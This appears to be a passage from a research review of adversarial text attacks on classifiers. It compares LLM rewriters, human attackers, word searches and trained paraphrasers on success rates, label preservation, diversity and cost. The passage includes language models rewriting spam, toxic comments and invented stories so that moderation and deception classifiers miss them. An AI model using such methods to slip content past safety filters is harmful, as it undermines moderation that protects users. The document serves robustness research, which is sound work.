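| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

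With GPT-4o, the elaborate version succeeded on an average of 67% of texts across the five datasets, and the simple one on 60%. Most of the difference comes from the spam text messages. Each success cost about 10 cents in GPT-4o fees with the elaborate version and 2.5 cents with the simple one. The explanations seem worth paying for only on texts where the simple version often fails.

On Llama, the simple version did better against both kinds of spam, but many of its rewrites were short fragments of the original, which the Llama model that checked similarity still accepted. The elaborate version's success on spam text messages fell from 62.9% to 40.6% when Sultana and colleagues raised the minimum similarity score from 5 to 7 out of 10.

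Some of the rewrites no longer fit their original label. One false claim held a congressman "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a failed solar company. The rewrite said only that he "supported" it, a different claim that could be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and that spam often lost its links and phone numbers. The high success rates on hateful and toxic texts are therefore hard to interpret, because a classifier is right not to flag a comment that has become polite.

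The same problem affects the test of whether the texts fool other classifiers. Between 68% and 100% of the successful rewrites from the elaborate version also fooled a classifier that was not used in the attack. The classifiers may have the same weaknesses, or the rewrites may have got past them because the comments were no longer toxic.

### People and language models with the same feedback

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same task. They used a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented and is right 78% of the time. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to reverse the label on one story. After every attempt, the attacker saw the new label, its confidence score and the results of all earlier attempts.

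Pfründer and colleagues used three open language models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, and chose Llama, the most effective overall, for the comparison with people. The number of attempts in the table is the average needed to reach the largest change in confidence, and it includes attacks that failed.

| Task | Success, people | Success, Llama | Attempts, people | Attempts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
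| Make an invented story seem true | 52.7% | 90.6% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Make a true story seem invented | 52.2% | 4.2% | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Across both tasks, people succeeded 52% of the time and Llama 54%, but Llama did very well at one task and rarely succeeded at making true stories seem invented. Up to ten rounds of detailed feedback didn't help it with the latter.

The reason seems to be that Llama made similar changes whatever the goal. Its versions were more polished and used fewer words about thinking, a pattern the classifier apparently associates with true stories. People adapted their changes to the goal. To make a story seem invented, for example, they used more words about thinking and fewer of the details that psychologists associate with real memories.

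Even an ordinary paraphrase often made the classifier label an invented story as true. Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase each story once, without mentioning deception or the classifier, and 35.4% of the invented stories changed label. When the prompt stated the goal, Llama's first attempt succeeded 53.8% of the time, so much of its success came from the way it normally writes.

The other two models were also better at making invented stories seem true than at making true stories seem invented, but the difference was smallest for Qwen. On true stories, Qwen lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with about 10 for both Llama and Gemma. On invented stories, Llama lowered it by 60 points, Gemma by 46 and Qwen by 35. The best attacker may therefore depend on which label the attack has to change.

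A separate group of raters judged whether each version still fitted a short summary of the original story. Llama's versions fitted about as well as the originals, but people's fitted less well. Pfründer and colleagues therefore removed the 70 lowest-rated human attacks, nearly a quarter of the total, from the results, but removed none of Llama's for this reason. They had already excluded 52 of Llama's 330 attacks because at least one version was too short.

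People were also expensive. They earned £9 an hour and took a median of 26 minutes, or about £3.90 for a single story.

### People who may only replace words

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) limited people to the edits a word-replacement attack can make. In the main task, 43 participants tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier on 170 movie reviews without changing the meaning. They saw the classifier's new confidence after each round of replacements. The researchers then ran four word-level attacks on the same reviews, with no comparable limit on queries.

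| Attacker | Success | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE-R | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| PSO with HowNet substitutes | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query figures are averages over the successful examples that kept the original sentiment. People needed about one-fiftieth as many queries as TextFooler because they could judge which replacements were worth trying, while the algorithms had to test many on the classifier.

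However, Mozes and colleagues didn't include in the 10.9 the queries used to help participants. The participants' screen coloured each word according to how much the classifier's confidence changed when that word was hidden. Calculating these colours takes one query per word, as does the ranking step in TextFooler. For a 200-word review, counting these queries would raise the total to about 211, even if the program calculated the colours only once. This is still fewer than any of the algorithms used, but it is close to BAE-R's 293.

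Only 58% of people's successful examples kept the original sentiment, so people produced a valid example for roughly 28% of the reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever, a participant changed "dullest" to "simplest", while TextFooler changed it to "neatest". Both changes made the classifier label the review positive, but human raters still found it very negative.

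Mozes and colleagues warn against directly comparing the success rates of people and algorithms, because nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts. They suggest limiting the algorithms to the same small number of queries as people. TextFooler would probably do badly under such a limit, because ranking the words of a long review would use up its queries.

Participants spent an average of 111 minutes on the four reviews in the main task, or about 28 minutes per review. Each earned $12.40 for the main and practice tasks combined, so a valid example cost around $11.

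## How many examples are different and keep their label

Mozes and colleagues checked whether successful examples kept the original sentiment, but most studies count every text that passes the automatic constraints and changes the label the victim assigns. This count overstates the yield of an attack that returns many texts per original, such as the trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues, which produced 19.6 successes per movie review. Some of the texts are nearly identical, and others have changed so much that the victim's new label is correct.

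*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) requires generated texts to have the same true label as the inputs, fool the classifier and be more diverse than the inputs. The paper tests diversity with additional classifiers that sort texts into categories. A new text passes if it belongs to all of its input's categories and at least one more.

For attacks that start from an original, we can define a useful yield in a similar way. Let kᵢ be the number of clearly different examples for original i that keep its label. The useful yield is then

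$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i.$$

If an attack finds 20 examples for one original, but they are variations on four wordings and one of those wordings no longer fits the original's label, k is 3. None of the experiments described so far reports k.

### Four ways to count different texts

Suppose the original is the negative review "The waiter was rude and our food arrived cold." An attack returns six rewrites, all of which fool the classifier:

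1. The waiter was impolite and our food arrived cold.
2. The waiter was impolite and our food arrived cold.
3. The waiter was impolite and our food arrived cold!
4. The waiter was impolite and our meal arrived cold.
5. Our food arrived cold and the waiter was impolite.
6. Nobody was friendly to us, and dinner needed reheating.

The simplest check removes exact duplicates, which leaves five texts. The version with the exclamation mark still counts as different.

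Another check compares short word sequences. Each of these rewrites contains six sequences of four words, ignoring punctuation. If texts that share at least 80% of their sequences count as the same, the two rewrites that differ only by an exclamation mark count as one, and four texts remain. The version with "meal" shares only half its sequences with the first rewrite, so it counts as different. Ren and colleagues, who found over 70% of their generated reviews unique, used a slightly stricter rule that excludes every text with a near-copy, which would leave three texts here.

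Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the number of character or word edits needed to turn one text into another. If we group texts that are at most two word edits apart, the version with "meal" joins the first three and there are three groups. But the rewrite that swaps the two halves of the sentence is eight word edits away from the first version, although it has the same meaning.

Sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces for texts, can solve this problem. A clustering algorithm groups texts whose embeddings are close together. Roth and colleagues first shortened the embeddings, then used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave unusual texts ungrouped. An encoder would probably put the first five rewrites close together and the last one apart, giving a count of two.

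| Measure | Different texts out of six | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 5 | A changed punctuation mark is enough to count as different |
| Four-word sequences | 4 | One replaced word is enough in a short text |
| Word edits | 3 | Reordering looks like a large change |
| Embedding clusters | probably 2 | The result depends on the encoder and the settings |

The choice of how to count different examples also matters for real attacks. Roth and colleagues print eight beam search paraphrases for the "quirky hipness" complaint, and no two are identical. None contains more than 73% of another's four-word sequences, so all eight would count as unique under Ren and colleagues' rule. Grouping paraphrases that differ by at most two word edits leaves three groups, and an encoder might well put all eight in one cluster.

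None of these measures detects whether a text has kept its label. All four would count "Lovely staff, and every dish was hot" as different, but it is a positive review. An attack can therefore look more diverse because it produces more examples that have lost their label.

Examples made from different texts can also repeat the same change. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that existing attacks often used the same word in many texts. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. A thousand examples that all contain "online" may reveal only one weakness in the classifier. Training can make such repetition worse. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that rewarding an attacking language model only for success narrowed the range of attacks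 it wrote.

### What further examples from a word search would cost

According to TextAttack's *search methods* documentation, a search applies changes until it reaches its goal or has nothing left to try. It therefore normally returns one example, which is enough to calculate a success rate.

Some attacks, such as BeamAttack, find more than one example but keep only one. SP-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, replaces a single word and collects up to 50 texts that change the classifier's label. It then returns the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency.

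A search could find more examples by continuing after its first success. In the earlier example of a 20-word review with ten substitutes per word, a ranking attack that succeeds after three replacements has used up to 50 queries, 20 of them for ranking. If several substitutes for the third word changed the label, the attack already has several examples without further queries, but they differ only in that word.

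To find a less similar example, the attack could restore the original and start with the fourth word in the ranking. It wouldn't have to rank the words again, so replacing three more words would take only 30 queries. But these words affect the victim less, so the attack might need to replace five, which would take 50. After two or three examples, it would probably run out of words that affect the victim much.

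LBA, the label-only attack of Guo and colleagues, continues after its first success but returns only one text. In a test on movie reviews, 28.8% of the proposals it sent to BERT changed the label. That is one further success for about every 3.5 queries, not counting the queries it uses to restore original words. This is surprisingly close to the trained paraphraser, which needs about 2.4 queries per success on movie reviews. But each of LBA's proposals changes only one word of the current text, and LBA sets no minimum similarity to the original.

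A beam search could also return other texts it has already tested. TextAttack's version keeps eight texts after each round by default. In the 20-word example, the third round tests 8 × 18 × 10 = 1,440 texts, and returning all those that change the label would require no further tests. These texts are likely to be very similar, because each differs by one word from one of only eight texts.

The third option is to restart the search. A search without any randomness would find the same example again, so the attacker would have to vary the order of the words or the starting text. Each restart costs about as much as the first search, and some restarts lead to the same result. If a search can end in m different examples with equal probability, r successful runs will find on average

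$$m\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{r}\right)$$

different ones. With ten possible examples, ten runs find about 6.5 of them. At 50 queries per run, each different example takes about 77 queries. In practice some examples are easier to reach than others, so the cost would be higher.

These are estimates, because hardly anyone has measured the cost of further examples. None of the comparisons between searches and trained generators includes it.

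### A count of all single-word changes

The closest measurement comes from Xu and colleagues, who counted how many words could change a classifier's label by trying every word in BERT's vocabulary, about 30,000, at every position in each text. For a 43-word news item, this takes about 1.3 million queries.

On average, 9.1% of the vocabulary (roughly 2,700 words) could change the label of a news item when placed somewhere in it, and 16.2% (roughly 4,900 words) could change the label of a movie review. The most effective 0.1% of words could change the label of at least 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

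Most of these changes are useless as adversarial examples, because the count includes replacements that make the text less fluent or change its meaning, such as "terrible" for "good" in a review. Berger and colleagues found an average of 0.72 close neighbours per word, which gives a 43-word text only about 31 close substitutes. Some originals probably have many adversarial examples with a single changed word, but far fewer than the thousands in the raw count.

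The brute-force count took 720 seconds per news item and 415 seconds per review on one graphics processor. Xu and colleagues also developed a faster method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each replacement will lower the victim's confidence. It tests the most promising replacements first and stops after a fixed number of consecutive failures. In their main experiments, it found changes for 8.5% of the vocabulary on news and 13.6% on reviews, so it missed relatively few. A search for several examples could use the same stopping rule, although Xu and colleagues' method needs full access to the victim.

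### Constraints that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested whether word-level examples met the constraints that the attacks were supposed to enforce. They showed people original texts and their changed versions and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of an older genetic attack averaged 2.70.

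People's answers depend on how the question is worded. In their test of TextFooler, Jin and colleagues asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. They counted similar as 1 and ambiguous as 0.5, and the movie reviews averaged 0.91. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts similar because they differ in only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

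Many of the examples were also easy to recognise as altered. People shown a mix of real movie reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler correctly identified 69.2% of them as real or altered, compared with 50% for guessing. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

The thresholds that Morris and colleagues then chose to match human ratings were a similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 for the surrounding text. With these thresholds and the grammar checker, TextFooler succeeded far less often:

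| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The number of adversarial examples fell just as sharply. TextFooler made 7,382 from 9,595 movie reviews in the training data under its usual constraints, but only 825 under the stricter ones.

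Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. With the strict constraints, success on short movie reviews was 10.6%. It rose back to 52.9% without the word-similarity limit, but only to 28.7% without the sentence encoder's threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. A more thorough search helped little. With the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the reviews but used 4,432 queries per review instead of 27.

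*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that such high thresholds also reject some replacements that people consider valid. The stricter success rates therefore probably underestimate how many texts have a valid adversarial example, and they don't mean that only about a tenth of TextFooler's original examples were acceptable.

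### Newer checks with people

Hauser and colleagues showed people a short piece of text before and after a word was replaced, with the replaced word highlighted, and asked how much they agreed that the meaning was the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

An example usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if all of them were. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of examples with i replacements, the share of valid examples is approximately

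$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With q = 0.24, an example with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, and an example with three has a 1.4% chance. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's successful examples and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

This test is much stricter than asking whether the label is still correct. A clumsy synonym for "film" may fail it even though the review is just as negative. When Mozes and colleagues asked people to rate the sentiment of the whole review, 93% of TextFooler's successful examples kept their label.

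*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these checks, tested nine word-level attacks on reviews with 378 participants. Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the adversarial texts and 88.8% of the unchanged originals. Since they mislabelled some originals too, some of the apparent label changes are due to ordinary reading errors or unclear reviews.

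Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which isn't significantly different from the accuracy on the originals. They labelled 63.5% correctly for PSO and only 55.4% for each of BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing between two labels. An attack can therefore have a high success rate largely because it changes the sentiment. Participants also recognised 60.3% of all the adversarial texts as computer-altered.

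CLARE did much better in the check by Xu and colleagues, keeping the original label in 83% of its movie reviews and 82% of its news items, compared with 69% and 80% for TextFooler. SP-Attack kept it in 93% and 87%, probably in part because it changes only one word. Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite order for TextFooler and CLARE, so a label preservation rate from one study is a poor guide to the rate in another.

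There is less evidence for learned generators. In *Q-FAKER*, four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. Their accuracy was 84% on the originals and 82% on the generated texts in one dataset, and 97% and 94% in the other. These drops in accuracy are much smaller than those for most word-level attacks, but the samples are small.

Language models could reduce the human work needed to check whether adversarial texts keep their labels. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label LBA's adversarial texts, and it gave the original label to 66.2% of the short movie reviews and 91.9% of the long ones. The volunteers did so for 70.4% and 90.6%, but they read texts made with a larger query budget. However, an attack could also fool the model that checks the labels, and LBA did fool a GPT-4o model when that model was the classifier under attack.

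### Success corrected for the label

Roth and colleagues measured both success and label preservation on Financial PhraseBank, so we can multiply the two to estimate how often each attack finds an example that keeps its label:

| Attack | Success | Label kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained paraphraser, low-diversity beam search | 79.9% | 59% | 47% |
| Word search with insertions and deletions | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |
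| Untrained paraphraser | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |

The word search no longer leads the trained paraphraser when only valid successes are counted. On the 159 test sentences, the products correspond to about 75 valid successes for the trained paraphraser, 73 for the search and 21 for the untrained paraphraser. Training still helps a lot, but the improvement is less than fourfold instead of sixfold.

The calculation is rough because, with 41 originals in the human check, each of the two lower label rates could be off by about 15 percentage points. The product could therefore be from about 35% to 59% for the trained paraphraser and from 32% to 59% for the search. The 100% for the untrained paraphraser comes from only 18 originals.

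Roth and colleagues also used only originals on which both the trained paraphraser and the word search had succeeded, so the 41 sentences weren't a random sample. They were probably easier to attack than average, and the label may survive less often on harder sentences.

Multiplying may also understate the paraphraser's success rate. The judges read roughly 6 to 12 selected examples for each original, and only one has to keep the label for the attack to succeed. If 59% is the share of examples that kept the label, and each of six examples had an independent 59% chance, at least one would keep it 99.5% of the time, and the corrected success rate would be close to 79.9%. The examples aren't independent, because many contain the same stock phrases and probably keep or lose the label together. The true rate is therefore likely to be between 47% and 80%, but someone would have to read the examples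 to find the valid ones.

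## When training a generator costs less in total

On the financial sentences, the trained paraphraser and the word search found valid examples at about the same rate, so cost may decide between them. Let T be the cost of training the generator, and c_search and c_gen the costs per original. For N originals, searching costs N × c_search in total, and generating costs T + N × c_gen. The totals are equal at the break-even point:

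$$N = \frac{T}{c_{search} - c_{gen}}.$$

All three costs must be in the same unit, such as seconds or queries. If generating costs at least as much per original text as searching, training a generator never lowers the total cost.

This formula ignores how many examples each attack produces. If y is the average number of valid, clearly different examples per original, each such example costs

$$\frac{T + Nc}{Ny} = \frac{T}{Ny} + \frac{c}{y}.$$

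The first part shrinks as the attacker covers more originals, but the second stays the same. A search has no training cost, so its cost per example is just c/y. Setting the two costs per example equal gives a break-even point that takes the yields into account:

$$N = \frac{T}{\frac{y_{gen}}{y_{search}}\,c_{search} - c_{gen}}.$$

None of the papers reports a break-even point. The figures below are calculated from the papers' published settings and a few assumptions, and their accuracy depends on both.

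### One hour of training

Ren and colleagues trained their review generator for about an hour on Rotten Tomatoes, or 3,600 seconds. It then took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for the gradient method FGSM. The break-even points are

$$\frac{3600}{0.05 - 0.014} = 100{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3600}{0.7 - 0.014} \approx 5{,}200.$$

The Rotten Tomatoes dataset has only 10,662 reviews, so an attacker who rewrites existing reviews would run out long before the generator cost less in total than TextBugger. On IMDB, where training took three hours, the break-even points are three times as high.

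The comparison with FGSM overstates FGSM's efficiency, because FGSM succeeded on only 25.7% of the reviews, while the generator succeeded on 87.1%. After adjusting for these success rates, the generator takes less total time after about 1,500 reviews instead of 5,200. The comparison with TextBugger depends on a doubtful timing. If TextBugger takes less than 0.01 seconds per text, as its developers say, the generator never takes less total time.

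With a slower search, training a generator would save time after fewer examples. TextFooler took about 17 seconds per film review in Yoo and Qi's timings. At that speed, the time saved would make up for an hour of training after about 210 reviews. However, TextFooler was attacking a larger classifier there, and training a generator against that classifier would probably take longer.

A generator that writes reviews from scratch can easily produce 100,000 texts. About 75% of its texts were valid and 70% were unique, so y is about 0.53 per generated text if valid texts are as likely to be unique as the others. Each valid, unique text then takes 6.9 seconds on average if the attacker generates 1,000 texts, 0.7 seconds for 10,000 and 0.03 seconds for a million.

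### Millions of training queries

The paraphraser that Roth and colleagues trained needs far more queries than its 48 per original suggest. In each pass through the Rotten Tomatoes data, it writes one paraphrase for each of the 2,972 training texts. After the pass, it writes 48 paraphrases for every training text, to update the baseline, and for each of the 367 validation texts. If the victim reads them all, one pass takes

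$$2{,}972 + 48 \times (2{,}972 + 367) = 163{,}244$$

queries. The strongest word search used 976 queries per original, which is 928 more than the trained paraphraser. One pass therefore pays off after about 176 originals, and a run of the maximum 100 passes after about 17,600.

A full-length run takes 16.3 million queries. The 297,200 queries for the training paraphrases are less than 2% of this total. The real number may be somewhat lower, because training can stop early and a program could avoid querying the victim classifier on paraphrases that break a constraint, since these get no reward anyway.

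Running the strongest word search on all 359 test reviews takes about 350,000 queries. The trained paraphraser needs about 17,000 for the same reviews, but the difference is only enough for two passes of training. For testing the classifier on this test set alone, searching therefore takes far fewer queries in total, once training is included.

The table shows the break-even points, measured in original texts, for three of the word-level attacks. On Financial PhraseBank, one pass takes 75,146 queries, and the maximum is 200 passes.

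| Attack replaced | Rotten Tomatoes, one pass | Rotten Tomatoes, 100 passes | Financial PhraseBank, one pass | Financial PhraseBank, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 40,800 | 4.1 million | 3,100 | 626,000 |
| IGA | 352 | 35,200 | 93 | 18,500 |
| Word search with insertions and deletions | 176 | 17,600 | 59 | 11,700 |

The paraphraser saves only four queries per movie review compared with TextFooler, which used 52. The paraphraser's higher success rate is a better reason to train it than the savings. Adjusting for success rates lowers the break-even point against TextFooler from 4.1 million reviews to about 920,000, which is still more than most attackers would need. On the TREC questions, the paraphraser used more queries per question than BAE-R.

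These figures are based on a single training run. Roth and colleagues trained three times for each setting and kept the best run. This triples the training cost, so the generator costs less in total than the strongest search only beyond about 53,000 movie reviews.

Most of the training queries come from the 48 paraphrases generated per text after each pass. Roth and colleagues suggest generating fewer during validation to save time. With 8 instead of 48, a pass would take 29,684 queries, and a 100-pass run would take fewer total queries than word replacement after about 3,200 original texts. But the baseline would be less accurate, and training might become even less stable.

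### The cost of a valid, distinct example

On Financial PhraseBank, the word search found a valid example for about 46% of the sentences. It used 1,331 queries per sentence, or about 2,900 per valid example.

For the trained paraphraser with low-diversity beam search, the corresponding share is 47%. If we count only one example per original, y is 0.47. But the paraphraser returns many successes per original. If each successful attack gave three clearly different wordings, and 59% of them kept the label, y would be 1.41. The three wordings are only an assumption. These are the queries per valid, distinct example after a full run of 200 passes:

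| Originals attacked | Word search | Paraphraser, one wording | Paraphraser, three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 32,100 | 10,700 |
| 10,000 | 2,900 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 2,900 | 420 | 140 |

The paraphraser costs less in total after about 11,000 sentences with one wording per original, or about 3,700 with three. A search that continued after its first success would also find more examples per original, which would delay the break-even point.

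For small jobs, the cost of training matters much more than the yield. On 1,000 sentences, the paraphraser would need to produce an average of about five valid, clearly different examples per sentence to match the search.

### Break-even points for XARELLO

XARELLO, the agent that learns which words to replace, needs fewer training queries. Przybyła and colleagues adapted it to fact checking in 20 passes, using 5 to 25 queries per text in each pass. This took between 360,000 and 1.8 million queries, including the tests after each pass. The adapted XARELLO needed about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK to attack BERT.

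| Task and victim | Queries saved per text | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours, LSTM | 902 | 230 to 1,150 texts |
| Fact checking, BERT | 139 | 2,600 to 12,900 texts |
| Propaganda, BERT | 50 | 6,600 to 33,200 texts |

For hard tasks, the true values are probably closer to the upper ends of the ranges, because most of XARELLO's early attempts fail. The range for rumours is low because BERT-ATTACK used nearly 1,000 queries per thread against the LSTM.

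On news articles, XARELLO also used fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK when attacking BERT, but it succeeded far less often. It needed about 970 queries per success, compared with 670 for BERT-ATTACK, so by this measure training XARELLO never saves queries.

### The work hidden behind 48 queries

A query count treats the paraphrases as free, but the paraphrase model is larger than the victim. Its file size is 892 MB, and the victim's on Rotten Tomatoes is 268 MB. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 223 million parameters for the paraphraser and 67 million for the victim. Suppose that the work grows with the number of parameters and tokens, and that each paraphrase is as long as the original. Writing 48 paraphrases then takes as much computation as

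$$48 \times \frac{223}{67} \approx 160$$

passes of the victim over one text.

This estimate may be too high, because about half of the paraphraser's parameters only process the original text, which they need to do just once. But the paraphraser generates one token at a time, while the victim processes a whole text at once, so the difference in running time could be larger than the difference in computation.

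Both attacks also run three models to check the constraints. Checking one candidate probably takes about as much computation as three victim passes, even though the three models together are slightly smaller than the victim. The grammar model, a version of ALBERT, reuses the same weights in all its layers, so it does far more computation than its size suggests. The contradiction model has to read both the original text and the candidate.

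| Work per movie review, in victim passes | Trained paraphraser | Strongest word search |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the victim | 48 | 976 |
| Writing paraphrases | 160 | 0 |
| Checking constraints | 144 | at least 2,928 |
| Total | about 350 | at least 3,900 |

The search tests the constraints before it queries the victim, so it checks at least 976 candidates. The table leaves out both the candidates that fail these checks and the language model that suggests the words.

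The paraphraser's total is more than seven times its query count, and the search's total is at least four times its query count. The paraphraser also writes and checks texts during training. With this work included, a paraphraser trained for one pass takes less work in total than the search after about 330 originals, instead of 176. If half of the search's candidates fail the constraints, that number falls to about 180, so the work that query counts leave out could largely cancel out between the two attacks.

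The paraphraser may not save any computation compared with TextFooler. TextFooler queries the victim on roughly 30 substitutes per review, not counting the ranking. If it checked only those, its total would be about 140 victim passes, less than half the paraphraser's. The totals would be equal if TextFooler checked about 100 substitutes, which is plausible because it considers up to 50 for each word.

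### When the victim changes

The break-even point only matters if the victim classifier stays the same until then. If a company tests its classifier on 359 new reviews every month, a full-length run of the paraphraser would take 49 months to break even with the strongest search, and most companies would update the classifier before then.

A generator may still work after the classifier is updated, since the new version may share weaknesses with the old one. If five more passes were enough to adapt the paraphraser, the attacker would have to use it on about 880 originals after each update to make up for the extra training. Nobody seems to have measured how many passes adapting it would take. Przybyła and colleagues expect XARELLO's benefit to depend on how often a platform updates its model and how well attackers retain what they have learned.

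Retraining the classifier on the adversarial examples is itself an update. After Ren and colleagues retrained their classifier on generated reviews, it correctly classified over 90% of the generator's other texts, so the generator's success rate fell below 10%. The generator would need more training to find the remaining weaknesses, and a tester who repeats this cycle has to train it again each time.

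A search can also need more queries after the classifier is updated. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes attacks on a retriever, a model that scores how well documents match a search request. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more with a small search than with a large one. The small search kept 8 texts and tried 8 variants of each for up to 128 steps. The large one kept 16 texts and tried 16 variants of each for up to 512 steps, so it could test 16 times as many variants. A tester who keeps the old query budget may therefore overestimate how robust the new classifier is. If the search needs a larger budget but the generator doesn't, training the generator starts to cost less in total after fewer examples.

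### Other victims and local copies

An attacker could also train one generator and use it against several classifiers. If it worked equally well on four, the attacker would need only a quarter as many originals for each to make training worthwhile. But generators are often much less effective against classifiers they weren't trained to attack. The one that Xu, Zhong and colleagues trained lowered the accuracy of its original target by about 20 percentage points, but lowered BERT's by only 4.

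Przybyła and colleagues write that adversarial examples don't transfer at all, but they didn't test this in their XARELLO experiments. Sultana and colleagues call their examples highly transferable, although some of those texts may no longer have fitted their original label. Transfer also helps searches, since an attacker can send a finished example to any number of victims. Transfer gives a generator an advantage over searches only if the generator can also write effective texts for the new victim from new originals.

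Training on a local copy of the victim avoids query limits. If the copy classifies 1,000 short texts per second on the attacker's own machine, classification takes about four and a half hours over a full 100-pass run of the paraphraser. The rest of the training then matters more to the total time. Roth and colleagues' runs took between 4 and 64 hours in total. That is enough time for 1,440 to 23,040 searches at ten seconds per original, or 240 to 3,840 at one minute each.

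A more thorough search can take only slightly longer on a local copy of the classifier. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a genetic algorithm that keeps a pool of 60 changed texts for up to 20 rounds. In the best case, it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%. The genetic algorithm took about 5% longer than BAE, but it changed nearly twice as many words and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals. For a company that tests its own classifier and can accept more changes, this search may be easier than training a generator.

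### Prompted models and falling prices

Prompting a ready-made language model requires no training. The attack by Sultana and colleagues used 0.025 GPU-hours per original in its simpler version and 0.117 in its more elaborate one. The time spent on a 4-hour training run would be enough to attack 160 originals with the simpler version or 34 with the elaborate one, and 64 hours would be enough for about 2,560 or 550. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different graphics processors and attacked different kinds of classifier. But it suggests that training can start to save GPU time after far fewer originals when the alternative is a prompted attack than when it is a word search.

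A prompted attack also doesn't need retraining when the victim changes. Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o attack a Llama classifier without telling it which model it was attacking. It succeeded on 48% to 61% of texts in four of the five datasets, and on 93% of the hateful or offensive tweets.

Lower prices don't necessarily change the break-even point. If an attacker pays a commercial service for every training and search query, a price cut reduces T and c by the same factor, so N stays the same. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, with 100-token texts and one-token answers, the 16.3 million training queries would cost about $3,400. If prices fell by a factor of 13, they would cost about $260, but training would still pay off only after 17,600 originals.

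The break-even point changes if the alternative to training gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of computing power has fallen much more slowly. As prompted attacks of the same quality get cheaper, an attacker who has already paid for training saves less on each original.

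We can calculate how much the attacker saves in total. Suppose they attack n originals a year, and each saves an amount s at first compared with the prompted attack. If this saving shrinks continuously at a rate d, all future savings add up to

$$\int_0^\infty n\,s\,e^{-dt}\,dt = \frac{ns}{d}.$$

If prices fall 13-fold per year, d is ln 13, or about 2.56. Total savings are then only 0.39 times one year's savings at today's prices, so training never pays off if it would take more than about five months to do so at today's prices.

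Prices may fall more slowly for an attack that an older model can already carry out. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the limit is about eight months.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower declines from January 2025 to July 2026. When Zhu compared the same models over time, the price per token fell by only about 7% a year. An index adjusted for quality fell by about 40% a year, entirely because the models on sale became more capable. Zhu couldn't establish from the data that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell at all.

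At 40% a year, the limit rises from five months to about two years, and at 7% it rises to about 14 years. An attacker who keeps using the same model is probably closer to 7%. Switching to a newer, cheaper model saves more only if its rewrites are as good, and benchmarks in mathematics or science don't measure that.
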